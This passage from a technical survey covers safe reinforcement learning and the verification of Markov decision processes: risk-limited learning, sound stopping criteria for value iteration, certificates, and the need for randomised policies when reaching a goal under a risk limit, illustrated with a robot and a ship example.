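*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) limits the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal, rather than forbidding unsafe states. The agent learns over many runs, and the limit applies to every run, including the early ones. Before each run, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions counted so far and puts an interval of half-width ε(s, a, s′) around each estimate. It then solves the linear program for a risk limit with two changes. First, it uses the probabilities within the intervals that give the highest reward, and adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Second, it adds 3ε̂(s, a) to the estimated probability that an action leads directly to the unsafe set, where ε̂(s, a) is the sum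 of that action's half-widths.

The factor of three follows from the formula for model error. One ε̂ covers the error in the direct probability of failure. The other two cover errors in the probabilities of moving to other states, since each optimistic probability may differ from the true one by up to two half-widths. The linear program multiplies this 3ε̂ margin by the expected number of times the action is used, as in r − r̂ = Ne.

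The resulting limit is very strict. Suppose the robot has a risk limit of 0.1 and the intervals must hold with 90% confidence. "Always detour" uses the detour five times per run, so each use may contribute at most 0.02 to the risk. The true probability of failure is 0.01, which leaves 0.01 for 3ε̂. With the half-widths that Mazumdar and colleagues use, 3ε̂ falls to 0.01 only after about six million attempts, about 60,000 of which fail.

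Until then, the agent needs a baseline policy that is safe from the start. Mazumdar and colleagues derive one from safe actions for every state that can lead directly to an unsafe state. A safe action has no chance of causing that transition. The robot has no safe action on the ramp. They also assume that every run ends within a known number of steps. This assumption is stronger than transience, since the robot's detour can take arbitrarily long, although a designer could impose a deadline.

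Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, look for the minimum-cost policy that reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. They train neural networks in a simulator, where failures during learning do no harm. Their method uses a discounted value, the expectation of γᵀ, where T is the time at which a run reaches the goal and failed runs count as zero. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this value is a lower bound on the goal probability, but it is loose for long runs. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.61 for the robot's detour and 0.68 for crossing, which ranks the two policies in the wrong order. With γ = 0.99 the bounds are 0.90 and 0.85, and the order is correct.

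Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. For the robot, dividing by the exact average would recover the true goal probabilities, but the algorithm has to estimate that average. The algorithm also replaces the simple discounted value with one that gives the agent more feedback before it reaches the goal, and the correction is only approximate for that value. The corrected quantity is therefore not a certified bound, and it can overstate safety because the correction always raises the value. The algorithm converges to policies that are locally optimal for this substitute problem.

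Pan and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal with a required probability p. With p set to 0.5, the agents succeeded in 78% of runs in a navigation task and 89% in a flight task, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier method given the same amount of training. In two walking and running tasks with random disturbances, they succeeded in 80% and 94% of runs. All four rates exceeded the required probability, but three were below 90%. In the one task where Pan and colleagues varied p, setting it to 0.8 or more raised costs sharply and hardly improved the success rate.

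### Learning probabilities without a model

An agent can also learn how likely each action is to succeed without ever estimating transition probabilities. Q-learning, the standard method, keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. After an action leads from s to s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in s′ and α is a step size that shrinks over time. The usual version multiplies the maximum by a discount factor, which makes the updates converge but changes the problem. The algorithm of Chang and Bansal, Quasar, removes the discount factor and fixes the values of goal states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0. Each time the robot tries the detour, the detour's value moves towards 1 if the robot reaches the goal, towards 0 if it fails, and towards the current best value at Start if it stays there.

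Chang and Bansal proved that in a transient MDP these values converge to the highest goal probabilities with probability one, provided the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof uses the contraction in the norm weighted by the largest expected absorption time, which the agent does not need to know. From some point on, the actions with the highest values form an optimal policy, but the agent cannot tell when that point has come. For 1,000 states with two actions each, Quasar stores a few thousand numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities would have two million.

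Quasar was tested on nine standard models, after the end components in three of them were collapsed. A version of Quasar that replays each run backwards brought the error at the starting state below 0.01 on all nine. An earlier method that estimates a model reached that accuracy on only two within 36 hours. Quasar needed at most 215 samples on six of the nine.

These six models are a special case, however, because their highest goal probability is exactly 1. The first update of each value uses α = 1, so after the first successful run, the backward replay sets every value along the path to 1. For the robot, this would give the detour a value of 1 instead of 0.95, and only later failures could correct it. In a seventh model, the true probability is 0.00002, and Quasar's final error was also 0.00002, the same error it would have if its estimate had stayed at the starting value of zero. The other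 two models test more directly whether Quasar can learn probabilities, and it used about 10,000 samples on one and 10 million on the other.

The tests use a step size of 1/n at the nth use of an action, so slow convergence is expected. If the robot has only the detour and updates after every step, the nth attempt multiplies the average error by 1 − 0.2/n. The error then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many attempts. The theorem also permits step sizes that shrink more slowly, which would avoid this. Quasar places no limit on risk during learning, and in the tests it chose actions uniformly at random, so it is suited to a simulator.

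If the agent can stay in a non-terminal state forever, Q-learning without a discount factor may converge to a wrong solution of the optimality equation, as value iteration can for the waiting robot. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, avoid this by evaluating one policy at a time. Their algorithm first estimates discounted values to find the states from which the current policy can never reach the target, because only these have a discounted value of zero. It fixes their values at zero, learns the undiscounted values of the other states, and changes an action only if the new one is strictly better. It does not need to collapse end components first, and it finds an optimal policy after finitely many rounds if the estimates are accurate enough. In practice, the algorithm treats every discounted value below some threshold as zero. This threshold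 must be below the smallest positive value, which is unknown. If the only route to the target takes 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.9, a threshold of 0.01 is too high, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005.

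## Errors in computed probabilities, 2014 to 2026

A program can compute the wrong risk even if every transition probability in its model is exact. Value iteration approaches the true values over infinitely many rounds, so the program has to stop early, usually once no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance from one round to the next. Most probabilistic model checkers, which compute reachability probabilities for a given MDP, use a default tolerance of one in a million. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this tolerance has no formal relation to the error in the final result.

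### Small changes and large errors

Suppose a state repeats with probability q and the run otherwise ends. Each round reduces an error of e to qe, a change of (1 − q)e, so the remaining error is q/(1 − q) times the last change. This factor is 4 for the robot's detour, where q = 0.8, and 9,999 when q = 0.9999.

In a slower version of the detour, each step reaches the goal with probability 0.000095, fails with probability 0.000005 and otherwise leaves the robot at Start. Success is still 19 times as likely as failure, so the risk is still 0.05. Value iteration from zero, with a tolerance of one in a million, stops after about 16,000 rounds and gives a risk of 0.04. A designer with a risk limit of 0.045 would wrongly conclude that the robot meets it. With a tolerance of one in 100,000, the program would stop after one round and give a risk of 0.000005.

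The computed probability is always too low, because the values after k rounds count only failures within k steps. An answer that is too low is merely pessimistic for a goal probability but dangerous for a risk. If the program started from 1 instead, it would stop at about 0.06 in this example, which is equally inaccurate but safe.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found an error in the probabilities computed by two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. In their example, an agent has to move forward twice in a row, succeeding with probability 0.01 each time, and returns to the start if either move fails. After two successful moves, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3, ends in failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts again. The correct probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both programs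 returned 0.7248. Only about one step in 25,000 ends the run, so the error is about 25,000 times the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to one in 100 million gave 0.7497, but a user who did not know the correct answer could not have told how close this was.

Hartmanns and Kaminski report that the problem was first found in models built to expose it, and that it also affects benchmarks and real case studies. In their own tests, value iteration gave some wrong answers, more often for expected totals than for probabilities. The same rule also fails for other quantities. Meggendorfer's *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a four-state chain for which PRISM's estimate of the long-run share of time in each state can be arbitrarily wrong.

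### Bounds from below and above

In 2014, Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts from zero and gives lower bounds, and the other starts from 1 in every non-absorbing state and gives upper bounds. When the two are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of the true value. For the robot's least possible risk from Start, the bounds are:

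| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.053 |

After 54 rounds the midpoint is within one in a million of 0.05. A designer who only wants to know whether some policy meets a limit can stop much sooner. After nine rounds the lower bound is above 0.04, so no policy meets a limit of 0.04. After ten rounds the upper bound is below 0.08, so some policy meets a limit of 0.08.

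*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof of a bound on the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be the number of rounds that the marking test for transience needs. A run from any state under any policy ends within I steps with probability at least ηᴵ, so the gap after nI rounds is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. For the robot, η is 0.01 and I is 2, and the formula guarantees the result only after about 262,000 rounds. The bound is loose because it assumes that every run relies on the least likely transition at each step.

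Interval iteration converges slowly on some models. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, it gave a correct answer in both PRISM and Storm but needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

The upper bounds can also converge to a value above the true probability if the MDP has end components outside its absorbing states. This happens when value iteration starts from 1 to compute the waiting robot's goal probability. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that 1 is often the only upper bound this method yields for general MDPs. The program therefore has to collapse the end components first or, when it minimises a probability, assign zero to the states that can avoid the target.

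Finding a valid stopping rule was harder for games in which two players choose their actions simultaneously. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) describes two earlier published rules that were wrong. One could produce supposed upper bounds that were below the true value, and the other failed to converge in games with end components. The paper gives the first valid rule, based on an analysis of how end components contain smaller ones.

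Expected times and costs, unlike probabilities, have no obvious upper bound from which to start interval iteration. Baier and colleagues derived one in 2017 from limits on the expected number of visits to each state. Hartmanns and Kaminski found that in practice this bound was so high that interval iteration needed many rounds to bring it down.

### Learning from the runs that have ended

Interval iteration allows for the possibility that all unfinished runs will succeed, or that all will fail. Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, narrows this range. For a fixed policy, let x(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps, and y(s) the probability that the run is still under way after k steps. Let u be the highest goal probability of any non-absorbing state, and s* a state that has it. A run from s* either succeeds within k steps or is then in some state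 whose goal probability is at most u, so

u ≤ x(s*) + y(s*) · u, and therefore u ≤ x(s*) / (1 − y(s*)).

The program does not know which state is s*, but it can use the largest such ratio over all states. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound. The goal probability from s therefore lies between

x(s) + y(s) · min x/(1 − y) and x(s) + y(s) · max x/(1 − y),

provided that y is below 1 in every state. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, the values after three steps are:

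| State | x | y | x/(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.00003 | 0.99996 | 0.75 |
| After one move forward | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| After two moves forward | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

All three ratios are equal, so the bounds coincide and the method finds the exact answer after three rounds instead of 300,000. This case is especially favourable because every run ends from the same state. The method works the same way for risk. For the robot that always takes the detour, the ratios after two steps are 0.05 at Start and 0.121 at Ramp, so the risk from Start is between 0.05 and 0.096. Interval iteration gives a range of 0.018 to 0.658 for the same policy.

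When the agent has choices, the policy that looks best over k steps may not be the best in the long run, and its ratios can be too low. In another of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the highest goal probability is 0.5, but after two rounds the largest ratio is only 0.29. Their algorithm therefore also tracks the value below which one of its earlier action choices would stop being the best, and it never lowers the upper bound past that value, which is 0.75 in this example.

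Quatmann and Katoen tested the method on 130 problems. It needed fewer rounds than interval iteration on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average. The gains were largest on problems that needed many rounds. A version that solves one strongly connected part of the model at a time was competitive even with ordinary value iteration. The method still requires the program to collapse end components first.

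### Guessing an upper bound and checking it

Hartmanns and Kaminski observed that ordinary value iteration is usually accurate in practice and only lacks a proof. Their method, optimistic value iteration, adds one:

1. Run value iteration from zero until the values hardly change.
2. Guess upper bounds by adding the permitted error to each value.
3. Apply the optimality equation once to the guesses. If none of them rises, they are valid upper bounds.
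4. If the guesses are too low, return to step 1 with a smaller tolerance.

Step 3 works because value iteration from zero starts below the guesses and stays below them each time the equation is applied, so its limit, the true value, cannot exceed them. The same argument shows that no non-negative solution of the equation can be smaller than the true value.

For the slow detour, a guess u for the risk passes the test if 0.000005 + 0.9999u ≤ u, which is true exactly when u is at least 0.05. The incorrect answer of 0.04 therefore fails, even with the permitted error of one in a million added.

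Hartmanns and Kaminski work through an example in which the true probability is 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.05. Ordinary value iteration stops at 0.42, an error of 0.08. The program's first guess at an upper bound, 0.47, rises to 0.476 when checked, so the program continues with a tolerance of 0.008. Its second guess, 0.524, falls to 0.519. By then the lower bound is 0.479, and the program returns the midpoint of the two bounds, 0.499.

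The program did not have to collapse the end component in the example. To compute a minimum expected cost, however, it has to collapse end components in which the agent can stay at no cost, because these make the least solution wrong.

The method is not guaranteed to finish. A guess can be a correct upper bound in every state and still fail the test, because the check may raise the value of one state while lowering others. Hartmanns and Kaminski found no endless runs in their 94 test problems, half on probabilities and half on expected totals. The method rarely took more than twice as long as ordinary value iteration, and the worst delays were often on problems where value iteration had given a wrong answer.

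### Relative speed

For expected totals, optimistic value iteration was faster than both interval and sound value iteration on most of these problems. For probabilities, it was faster on all but six when every method received the same simplified model. When Hartmanns and Kaminski also counted the time spent simplifying the model, no method was clearly fastest.

All these variants can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of states, for example when an agent must toss 50 heads in a row. Linear programming takes only polynomial time, but value iteration needs less memory and is easier to apply to very large models. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the worst case for Markov chains. The method guesses the values of selected states and solves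 the rest of the chain as if these guesses were correct. One more update at a guessed state then shows whether the guess was too high or too low. With this method, the exponent in the number of updates grows only with the square root of the number of states.

They also tested a practical version for MDPs against the earlier variants on 474 problems:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Every method took less than 0.1 seconds | 170 |
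| All methods were within 10% of each other | 135 |
| An earlier method was fastest, by at most 15% on average | 83 |
| The new method was fastest, by at least 27% on average | 86 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on nearly two thirds of the problems. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compared value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming on three sets of benchmarks, with both rounded and exact arithmetic. They recommend value iteration, including the optimistic version, as a sensible default, but found other methods preferable in specific settings.

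### Rounding

Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Hartmanns (2021) warns in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that these errors can accumulate and interact in ways that are hard to predict. Rounding can also change which states are dead ends. Suppose a state returns to itself with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ and otherwise leads to the goal, so the process eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. In double precision, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1. If the program then treats the state as absorbing, it computes the probability of reaching the goal as 0.

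Hartmanns's remedy uses the ability of modern processors to round every result down or every result up. The program rounds down when it computes lower bounds and up when it computes upper bounds. The true value therefore always lies between the two bounds despite rounding errors, although these errors may prevent the gap between the bounds from closing completely.

Kohlen and colleagues report that the published description of sound value iteration omits a detail that matters on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also report that the model checker mcsta ran forever on some inputs when it used interval iteration for expected totals. They therefore wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after a small trusted core has checked every step of the proof. Their proof covers everything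 from the mathematics of MDPs to the low-level code, including the rounding.

Kohlen and colleagues built this verified code into mcsta and ran it on 49 problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. The code was about as fast as the unverified versions and reached a precision of one in a million every time. The proof does not cover the parts of mcsta that read the model and collapse its end components.

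### Certificates for any finite MDP

A certificate lets one check an answer without trusting the program that found it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the certificates of Funke and colleagues to MDPs that are not transient. One confirms an upper bound on a probability by applying the optimality equation once and checking that no value rises, as in optimistic value iteration.

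Lower bounds need more information, because the earlier inequalities would certify a positive least risk even for the robot that can wait. The new certificates add a number r(s) for each state, which limits how many steps away the unsafe set can be. It is zero in the unsafe set, and elsewhere it must satisfy, for every action a,

r(s) ≥ 1 + the smallest r(s′) among the states s′ to which a may lead.

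Any non-absorbing state with a positive lower bound on risk must have a finite r. For the original robot, r(Start) = 2 and r(Ramp) = 1 pass this check. If the robot can wait, r(Start) must be at least 1 + r(Start), so it is infinite, and the certificate can only give Start a lower bound of zero.

For a lower bound on the highest goal probability, r measures the distance to the goal and needs to satisfy the inequality for only one action that does not lower the expected value. A certificate for the claim that the waiting robot can reach the goal with probability 1 fails because only waiting preserves that value, and waiting never brings the robot closer to the goal. For the true value, 0.95, the certificate passes because the detour also preserves the value and can lead directly to the goal.

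Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that any bounds that pass these checks are correct, and used Isabelle/HOL to generate a program that performs the checks with exact fractions. Bounds from interval iteration often fail these checks because rounding has pushed a value slightly in the wrong direction. Directed rounding reduces the number of failures, as does smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the old and new values. Smoothing leaves the solutions of the equation unchanged and makes the values keep rising or falling by a clear margin, but it slows convergence. The best version of interval iteration in their tests combined directed rounding with smoothing that gave the old value a weight of 5%.

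Chatterjee and colleagues used 447 test problems, mostly from the same benchmark collection. Policy iteration with exact fractions or this version of interval iteration produced valid certificates for 396 of them within 15 minutes. Producing a certificate took up to about twice as long as ordinary policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Running the separate verified checker roughly doubled the total time for policy iteration again, mainly because the checker was slow to read its input files. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to a million states, but producing certificates usually exceeded the time limit on models with more than ten million. Checking certificates also helped the researchers find and fix bugs in their additions to Storm. A valid certificate applies only to the MDP that the checker receives, so checking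 it cannot reveal a mistake in translating the designer's description into that MDP, or transition probabilities that were wrong to begin with.

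## The best chance of success under a risk limit, 2018 to 2026

Suppose a designer wants the robot to reach the goal as often as possible, but to fail in at most 4% of runs. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) proved in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* that, without such a limit, a deterministic stationary policy is enough to achieve the highest chance of reaching a target before an unsafe set. Their result covers a continuum of states, provided every run enters one of the two sets and the model satisfies mild continuity conditions.

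Under a risk limit, the best chance of success depends on whether the agent can stop trying. In a transient MDP, the probability of reaching the goal and the risk add up to one, so the safest policy is also the most likely to succeed, and the designer only has to check that its risk is low enough. A robot that can wait at Start can instead accept a lower chance of success for a lower risk, and stationary policies are then no longer sufficient.

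### The safety function

*Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) studies the transient case, with a cost to minimise. Its safety function S gives, for each state, the probability that a run from that state enters the forbidden set before the target. Despite its name, S measures risk, so lower values are safer. It can be computed in the same way as an expected cost. A policy is p-safe from a state s if S(s) is at most p.

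Wisniewski and Bujorianu then minimise the expected cost among p-safe stationary policies. Their main theorem is that this problem has no duality gap, which means that the least cost equals the best lower bound obtainable by adding a penalty on risk, weighted separately for each starting state. The result holds when the limit applies to one starting state, but it can fail when a single policy has to meet the limit from every state. An example is the robot without "wait", with the risk limited to 0.116 from both Start and Ramp. The risk from Ramp is 0.1 plus a fifth of the risk from Start, so the risk from Start can be at most 0.08, and the fastest such policy takes four steps. The bound for Start is only 2.8 steps, because it is calculated without the requirement at Ramp and so allows a risk of 0.116 from Start.

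A limit on total risk depends on all the states at once, which makes large problems hard to solve. Wisniewski and Bujorianu therefore also propose a condition that one can check in each state separately. A policy is q-relatively safe if, in every state, the probability of failing in the next step is at most q times the probability of reaching the target in that step. With q = p/(1 − p), this guarantees a risk of at most p from every state, but the condition is stricter than necessary. For p = 0.12, q is 0.136, and the ramp does not meet the condition because its ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 0.143. However, "always detour" has a risk of 0.05 from Start and 0.11 from Ramp, both within the limit.

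### Goal probability as a long-run average

Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, allow runs that never end. They give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the goal set and 0 for every other step, and consider the long-run average reward per step. A run that reaches the goal stays there, so its average tends to 1 however late it arrives, while a run that never reaches the goal averages 0. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, and the same argument with the unsafe set gives the risk.

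Long-run averages stay finite even when expected visit counts do not. A robot that waits at Start forever visits it infinitely often, which makes the flow equations for expected visits meaningless, but its long-run share of time there is 1. The method requires that the agent never leave the goal or unsafe set after entering it. Because of this requirement, Li and Guo (2025) could not use the method in *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, which studies obstacles that change from step to step, such as other aircraft. They instead add the number of steps so far to the state and use a form of value iteration.

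The linear program for the best goal probability under a risk limit ρ has two unknowns for each state-action pair. One, z(s, a), is the long-run share of time in which the agent is in s and uses a. The other, x(s, a), plays the role of the occupation measure and counts uses before the run settles down. The program is

maximise the sum of z(s, a) over the goal states

subject to, for every state s,

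Σₐ z(s, a) = Σ p(s | s′, a′) · z(s′, a′),

Σₐ z(s, a) + Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′),

with the sum of z(s, a) over the unsafe states at most ρ, and no unknown negative. The first equation balances arrivals and departures in the long run. The second is the flow equation with an exit, because a run that arrives in s can now either move on or settle there.

For the robot that can wait, let d be the expected number of attempts at the detour, y the expected number of crossings and u the probability of waiting forever. The equations reduce to

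- u + 0.2d + 0.8y = 1;
- goal probability = 0.19d + 0.7y;
- risk = 0.01d + 0.1y.

The detour gives 19 units of goal probability per unit of risk and the ramp gives only 7, so the robot should never cross. With a risk limit of 0.04, the solution is d = 4, y = 0 and u = 0.2, and the goal probability is 0.76.

Ávila and Junca tested their method on an object that drifts in the wind across a grid of 100 by 20 squares, with risk limits of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.8. From some squares no policy met the limit, and the number of such squares fell as the limit rose. In their version, the object can still reach the goal after hitting an obstacle. In the simulated paths, once the object had hit one obstacle, the policy no longer steered it away from the others, because the limit covers only the probability of ever hitting one.

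### Why the stationary policy fails

Ávila and Junca use a standard construction to turn a solution of the program into a policy. The policy chooses actions in proportion to z in states where z is positive, and in proportion to x elsewhere. For the robot, waiting is the only action at Start with positive z, so the policy always waits there. Its goal probability is therefore zero, although the program gives 0.76.

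The construction is correct for a single objective. If each failure carries a fixed penalty, the resulting policy maximises goal probability minus the total penalty for failures. But at the penalty that corresponds to the risk limit, several policies can tie. For the robot, this penalty is 19, at which "always wait" and "always detour" both have a value of zero. Ávila and Junca assume in their proof that the constructed policy also has the long-run shares found by the program, but it may not when policies tie. Omidi and colleagues point out that the construction gives an optimal policy when the limit is slack, meaning that the best policy without the limit already meets it.

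Any stationary policy that waits at Start with probability below 1 eventually leaves for good, so its risk is at least 0.05. Always waiting is therefore the only stationary policy that meets the limit of 0.04, and it never reaches the goal.

Omidi and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as a probability allows. Their example is the one with the actions "stay" and "try", where an agent that keeps trying fails with probability β and succeeds with probability 1 − β. Set the risk limit at β(1 − β), which is slightly less than β. The proof has two parts:

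- A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability ends up with a risk of β, which breaks the limit. Only "always stay" remains, and its goal probability is zero.
- A lottery policy decides at the outset to try at every step with probability 1 − β, and otherwise to stay forever. Its risk is (1 − β)β, exactly the limit, and its goal probability is (1 − β)².

With β = 0.1, the goal probability is 0.81 for the lottery policy and zero for the best stationary policy. With β = 0.005, the difference is 0.99. A loss this large occurs only when the limit almost allows the agent to try at every step. In the second case the limit is 0.004975, and raising it by 0.000025 would let a stationary policy reach the goal with probability 0.995. A designer who finds that a stationary policy performs badly should therefore check how a slight change in the limit affects the result.

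### One random switch

The lottery policy that Omidi and colleagues construct from the linear program follows one stationary policy at first and later switches to another for good. Before the switch, it chooses actions in proportion to x, and afterwards in proportion to z. On each visit to a state s before the switch, it switches with probability

z(s) / (z(s) + x(s)),

where z(s) and x(s) are sums over the actions in s. One bit of memory records whether the switch has happened. Omidi and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the program's optimal value in every finite MDP in which some policy meets the limit.

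For the robot, the probability of switching is 0.2/4.2, or 1/21. Each time it is at Start, it gives up with probability 1/21 and waits forever, and otherwise tries the detour. The probability q of giving up at some point satisfies

q = 1/21 + (20/21) · 0.8 · q,

so q is 0.2. The robot reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and fails with probability 0.04. A stationary policy that waits with probability 1/21 and otherwise takes the detour uses the same draw at every visit, but it forgets the result. It resumes the detour after each wait, and its risk is 0.05.

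A simpler policy gives the same probabilities. The robot makes one random draw before it sets out. With probability 0.8 it commits to taking the detour at every step, and otherwise it waits forever. A time-dependent policy that needs no memory beyond the step count also gives the same probabilities. It takes the detour with probability 0.8 at the first step, 0.762 at the second and 0.719 at the third, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. Each value is the probability that a robot still at Start at that step would have chosen the detour in the initial draw.

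Omidi and colleagues also work through a larger example with six states, three actions and a risk limit of 0.15:

| Policy | Goal probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, used before the switch | 0.5905 | 0.1875 |
| Stationary, used after the switch | 0.3832 | 0.0426 |
| One random switch | 0.5369 | 0.15 |

The last row lies on the straight line between the other two, so randomly choosing between those two policies at the start, with probability 0.74 for the riskier one, would do equally well.

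Whether a policy is stationary depends on how the designer defines the states. If the designer adds an action that leads to an absorbing state "stopped", the optimal policy becomes stationary. The program with two sets of unknowns does not require finding the end components first.

Omidi and colleagues show that a single deterministic stationary policy gives the lowest risk from every state, so deciding whether any policy meets the limit requires no lottery. If the starting state is random, only the average of these lowest risks has to meet the limit. They computed the lowest risks for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright despite random disturbances, in a model with about 3.3 million state-action pairs. For comparison, they approximated the set of surely safe states with an existing method based on discounting. The approximation included some states from which the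 rod has a positive probability of falling too far under every policy, and the error grew with the amount of discounting. The marking test would also find the set of surely safe states exactly.

### What the 1984 paper had shown

Hordijk and Kallenberg published two papers on constrained problems in 1984. The one on transient policies explains why stationary policies are sufficient when every run ends. The other, *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, is about long-run average rewards with limits on linear functions of the long-run shares of time. It covers all finite MDPs, including those in which a run can settle in any of several groups of states. Hordijk and Kallenberg found that an optimal policy is in general randomised and not stationary, gave an algorithm to compute one, and derived conditions under which a stationary policy is sufficient.

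Since goal probability and risk are long-run averages, reaching the goal under a risk limit is a special case. The linear program and the need for non-stationary policies were therefore known 34 years before Ávila and Junca, who believed that no one had studied this or any similar problem. The policy with a single random switch comes from a 2002 paper by Krass and Vrieze. Omidi and colleagues credit both earlier works. Their own contributions are proving that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1, finding that Ávila and Junca's policies can be suboptimal, and applying the older construction to reachability.

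The three-state example was not entirely new either. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) describe an agent that can stay where it is or leave, and leaving is equally likely to end in success or failure. With a risk limit of 0.1, the probability that it ever leaves should be 0.2, which no stationary policy can achieve. They prove that a single random choice between two deterministic stationary policies is always enough for this kind of problem.

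Their main subject is recurrence, which requires the agent to visit certain target states infinitely often. Suppose a robot at a junction can go to either of two stations, returns to the junction after each visit, and must keep visiting both. A deterministic stationary policy always sends the robot to the same station, and choosing randomly between two such policies at the start only determines which station that is. An optimal policy can instead be a random choice between two stationary policies that randomise their actions, or between two deterministic policies that use one extra bit of memory to record which target the agent visited last.

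Wagner and colleagues also ask how many samples an agent needs if it does not know the transition probabilities but has a simulator. To bring both the goal probability and the risk within ε of their required values, the number of samples per state-action pair is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

B / ε²,

where B is the longest expected time that any deterministic stationary policy needs to settle down. They show that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For the robot, B is 5, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 50,000 samples before the other factors. The guarantee lets the policy exceed its risk limit by ε, which would be a quarter of a limit of 0.04. A designer who needs the limit to hold exactly should therefore give the algorithm a stricter one.

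### Stopping after seven steps

The robot can do nearly as well without any random draw. If it takes the detour for at most n steps and then waits forever, it finishes with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so

- its risk is 0.05 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ);
- its goal probability is 0.95 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

For n = 7 the risk is 0.0395 and the goal probability is about 0.751. For n = 8 the risk would be 0.0416, which is above the limit. The deterministic policy's goal probability is thus less than 0.01 below the optimum of 0.76. The robot can make up the difference with one random choice. If it is still at Start after seven steps, which happens in about one run in five, it tries the detour once more with probability 0.23 and then waits forever.

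Discounted problems also have optimal policies like this one. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, whenever some policy meets the limits, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step it may depend on time and randomise, but it uses at most as many extra actions as there are limits. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) points out that such policies need only a few random draws in any run, whereas a randomised stationary policy may need infinitely many. The robot's problem is not discounted, but one of its optimal policies has this form.

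A time limit works well for the robot because a single attempt at the detour carries little risk. If the ramp were the only route, one crossing would have a risk of 0.1, and every deterministic policy that met a limit of 0.04 would have to wait forever. A randomized policy could cross once with probability 0.4 and otherwise wait, which would give a risk of 0.04 and a goal probability of 0.28.

### A ship that can anchor

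Omidi and colleagues tested their method on a version of Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship must steer through a current or wind. The ship sails along a river towards a port and fails if it hits an island or crosses the river's boundary. It can anchor safely for any length of time in an area of shallow water on the way. The wind is random and on average pushes the ship backwards at half the ship's own speed and sideways at three quarters of that speed. The researchers divided the river into a grid with a spacing of 0.1, one thirtieth of the river's width, and estimated each transition probability from 100 simulated moves.

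They then varied the required safety, which is one minus the risk limit:

| Required safety | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.6691 | 0 | 0.3309 |
| 0.85 | 0.4013 | 0.4487 | 0.1500 |
| 0.95 | 0.0829 | 0.8671 | 0.0500 |

At 0.65 the requirement has no effect, because even the policy with the highest chance of reaching the port fails less often than the limit allows. Tightening the requirement to 0.85 means about 1.5 fewer arrivals for every failure prevented, and tightening it further from 0.85 to 0.95 means about 3.2 fewer. At 0.95, the ship spends the rest of the run at anchor in 87% of cases. The policy meets the requirement, but a designer who needs the cargo to arrive would probably look for a different ship or route.

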